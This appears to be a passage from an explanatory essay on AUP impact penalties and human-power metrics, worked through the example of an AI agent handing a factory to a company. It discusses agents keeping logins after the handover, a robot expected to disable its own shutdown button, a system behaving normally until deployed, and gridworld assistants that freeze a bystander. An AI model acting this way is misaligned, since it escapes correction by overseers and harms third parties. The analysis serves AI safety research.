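Too few runs have the opposite effect, because AUP counts the size of every difference, including those due to luck. Suppose each run either succeeds or fails, the true success rate is 0.40 on all ten goals, and the factory changes nothing. With 100 runs per goal in each condition, the measured rates will typically differ by about 0.055, which gives a ratio of about 0.14. With 10,000 runs, the ratio would be about 0.014. An auditor can estimate this error by comparing two separate sets of runs without the factory,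 since any penalty between them must be noise.

### Changes after the test

A company could pass the test in January and then sign a maintenance contract with the agent in March. If the contract comes with a login that works with probability 0.9, the ratio rises from zero to 0.3375. The January results would not show this change, but repeating the test would, and so would comparing the company's current list of credentials and contracts with the January list.

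The first test should include the contract if the auditor can foresee it. If there is a 50% chance that the company signs after 100 steps, and γ is 0.996, the agent already has a gain of 0.5 × 0.996^100 × 0.27, or about 0.09 per goal, at the handover. A simulation that stopped after 50 steps would miss all of this gain.

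## What a low score does not show

In a comment on one of Turner's essays on AUP, a reader described an AI system that invents a much better solar cell. The invention would make the system's owner richer and more powerful at other people's expense, and the reader thought AUP would forbid that. The reader added that this might sound like a good thing, but it would give people a reason to use AI systems without AUP.

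Turner replied that an idealized version of AUP doesn't directly penalize an agent for giving its user power. The published formula gives the same result in the simplest case. If the agent builds the factory under the company's control, with every channel closed and no spillover, the agent's penalty is zero however rich the company becomes.

A low score can count for or against attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP may leave an agent free to do valuable work for others, or the score may omit what the owner can now do to everyone else.

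### Whether AUP blocks useful work

The same reader expected an AUP agent to make very few paperclips, because making them takes factories and factories have a large impact. Turner asked why a few paperclip factories would count as a large impact, and pointed out that AUP is a trade-off rather than a ban. He expected AUP agents to be competitive on tasks of limited scope, such as construction or perhaps answering questions, but not on many others. He also conceded that when a job requires a lot of power, AUP impedes a well-meaning agent as much as a bad one.

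The factory example supports Turner's point about construction, since the agent can build for the company without any penalty. But a continuing role can incur one. Suppose the company wants the agent to stay on as its maintenance engineer, which adds 0.15 to the task reward. The job comes with a login that has a 90% chance of working permanently. At a λ of 0.67, the login adds a penalty of 0.23, so the agent turns the job down. At a λ of 0.4, the penalty is about 0.14 and the agent accepts. Lowering λ therefore lets a developer sell a maintenance service that a more careful competitor can't.

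Turner expects this kind of pressure, and said in the same reply that impact measures are burdensome enough to tempt people to cut corners. On AXRP, he imagined a knob that sets how much impact an AI system may have. Many developers would each decide how far to turn it, and he expected somebody to turn it too far. Elsewhere, he raised the concern that humans could gradually lose control through many separate systems, which limiting one agent does little to prevent.

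### What the owner can do to other people

A weapons factory gets the same score as a bicycle factory if the agent can't use either and neither affects its auxiliary goals. *Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that giving users more power can be dangerous in itself, for example when it helps someone plan an attack. It can also set people's interests against each other. For example, a right to have personal information erased strengthens the person who wants it gone at the expense of people who want to publish or search for it.

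Another of Turner's readers described an assistant whose job is to keep its owner healthy. Its badly written reward function gives a dead owner the highest score, because the dead can't get sick. Killing the owner wouldn't make the assistant more powerful, and would probably get it shut down, so an increase-only penalty wouldn't discourage it. Turner agreed that such an agent might still do bad things, but said they weren't catastrophes in the sense he meant.

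Turner conjectures that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If the conjecture is right, a penalty on the agent's power covers the worst cases. But the conjecture is about what AI agents do with power, so it does not cover a company that receives a factory from an AI and uses it against its neighbors.

A handover therefore makes it more important to answer Filan's question on AXRP about why AUP measures the robot's abilities instead of ours. Turner's answer relied on people still being able to correct the agent. That protects only people who can do so, such as the company that can dismiss the agent, and not a farmer downstream of the factory.

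### Counting the goals that people can reach

The alternative is to measure human power directly. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 metric roughly counts the goals each person can reach:

X = Σ V(g)²

Power = log₂ X

V(g) is the probability that the person reaches goal g if they pursue it. Because V(g) is squared, two outcomes the person is certain to reach give an X of 2, whereas four outcomes with a 50% chance each give an X of only 1.

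The probabilities depend on how well the owner chooses. Suppose each setting on the factory's control panel serves a different goal, and the owner is about 20 times as likely to pick the right setting as any particular wrong one. With 19 settings, the owner picks the right one 53% of the time, and X is about 5.3. With 100 settings, those figures fall to 17% and 2.8. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, 19 settings is about the best number for this owner. An agent that hands over a factory nobody can operate has given the company little power, even if AUP shows that the agent kept none.

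To combine people's power into one score, Heitzig and Potham in effect add up 1/X for everyone affected and penalize the robot for a higher sum. Someone with very few options adds a lot to the sum, so the robot gains most by helping the people with the fewest options. Heitzig and Potham also apply an exponent slightly above 1 to the sum, which discourages the robot from trading people's power now against their power later.

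### One owner or several

Suppose four people can each reach four goals for certain, so the sum is 4 × 1/4, or 1. The new factory could serve 12 further goals, each to make something for one person's own use. The invented figures below compare three ways of handing over the factory.

| Who gets the factory | Effective number of goals (X) | Sum of 1/X | AUP ratio for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the agent doesn't build it | 4 each | 1.00 | 0 |
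| One owner, who can choose any of the 12 | 16 for the owner, 4 for the others | 0.81 | 0 |
| All four, with machine time for three goals each | 7 each | 0.57 | 0 |
| All four, who draw lots for a single order | 4.75 each | 0.84 | 0 |

Dividing the machine time scores much better than having one owner. With a single owner, the sum can't fall below 0.75, even if that owner has unlimited options. But shared ownership doesn't guarantee a good score. Drawing lots gives each person a one-in-four chance at each of the 12 goals, and such unreliable options count for so little under the metric that a single owner scores slightly better.

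Heitzig and Potham reach a similar conclusion about resources in general. Their robot would usually split them equally between two people, and would concentrate them only if power grew very steeply with resources.

The metric also counts third parties. Suppose a mechanic nearby can make a living in two ways, and the new factory ends one of them. The mechanic's X falls from 2 to 1, which raises the sum by 0.5. This outweighs the 0.43 gained by dividing the machine time, so by this measure the agent shouldn't build the factory under any of the three arrangements. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect a person's last real choice. No gain for another person who already has a choice can offset its loss. The rule is much milder for people with many options. Taking one option from someone with 100 can be offset by giving two to someone else with 100, or five to someone with 200.

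Many people would think that canceling a factory for the sake of one mechanic is too strict. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but defend it as a way to protect minimal individual rights.

They also say they haven't studied people's ability to affect other people's power, which is the main worry about the owner. Suppose the single owner could also use the factory to take away one of a rival's two options. This gives the owner a seventeenth goal, which lowers the sum by 0.004. If the owner is equally likely to pursue any of the 17 goals, the rival's expected loss raises the sum by 0.03, so the metric counts against handing over that ability. If the modeled chance of the owner using it is one in a thousand, the rival's loss adds only 0.0005 and the metric favors the handover. A threat could therefore look harmless because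 it works so well that the owner never has to carry it out.

The metric has had little testing. In all five training runs in a small gridworld, a robot trained to increase one person's power learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go. The grid had only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot would divide power between people.

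Measuring human power also doesn't replace measuring the agent's power. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help. The robot might do research that only it could understand and so gain more power than the people it was helping. An auditor of a handover therefore needs both AUP, to measure the agent's gain, and the human-power metric, to measure the effect on the owner and the neighbors.

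### Helping one person at another's expense

The bystander experiments mentioned as a model for testing the owner's control show that an assistant can harm a third party without being told to. The researchers generated 400 random layouts on a 5×5 grid, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. In each layout, they trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither assistant's reward included the bystander. The bystander lost empowerment, measured over the next three steps, in 27% to 96% of layouts, and the table breaks down this range.

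| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made little difference when the assistant could move only nearby boxes, but a large difference once it could freeze the bystander for three steps. According to the researchers, the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to serve. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less to gain by freezing them. A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm, perhaps because one that can move any box has more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone.

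In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. None of the assistants used AUP, so the experiments don't show how much it would have helped. But an assistant standing on someone's goal can walk away at the next step, so its own attainable utility may hardly change even while the bystander cannot reach the goal.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. A company that paid for a factory might object to the same trade-off, and the experiments can't show how much weight its neighbors should get.

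These figures measure empowerment, which can differ from the ability to reach goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. If the robot lets the person flip seven switches unrelated to those goals, the person has 9 bits of empowerment but can reach none of the goals. If the robot disables the switches and lets the person reach any goal they choose, empowerment is only 3.7 bits.

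That case is deliberately extreme, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment and a score based on reaching goals usually rose together, but they were far from interchangeable. In a handover, a company could get a control room full of working switches and still be unable to choose what the factory makes. An auditor who measures the owner's empowerment should also check whether the owner can get particular products made.

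### What a trained agent wants

The calculations so far have assumed that the AUP formula describes what the agent pursues. Turner later added a warning to the AUP essays that this view of reward is mistaken. Reward changes an AI system during training, but the resulting system does not necessarily pursue the reward. He compares reward to a learning rate, the setting that controls how strongly each training example changes the system.

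On AXRP, Turner gave the example of an agent that should try to see red forever. A designer can specify a reward for this with a webcam, but a system trained on that reward might not try to see red. Filan described a worse possibility, in which a system with some other goal behaves normally until people deploy it.

A low score does not show what an agent has learned. This matters a great deal for an agent trained with the penalty as part of its reward, and less for one like the full version of AUP in the gridworlds, which used a perfect model to calculate the penalty and planned accordingly. Suppose a trained agent gives up its login in 10,000 simulated handovers. It may have learned not to keep any control over what it gives away, or it may have learned only to delete passwords that look like the ones in the simulation. Both habits would earn the same reward in training, but the second could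 fail at a real factory that uses digital keys.

Turner also said he wouldn't call a capable AUP agent corrigible (willing to accept correction). AUP discourages manipulation only when it is a way to gain power. More generally, an agent can lower a penalty on its own future options by restricting those options.

Turner's warning applies less to an auditor's measurement of what the agent could do than to a training penalty. If the company has cancelled every login and its own engineers can run the machines, the agent can't use those routes, whatever its motives. A company that leaves a login open because the agent was trained with AUP is relying on the agent's motives, which the formula doesn't guarantee.
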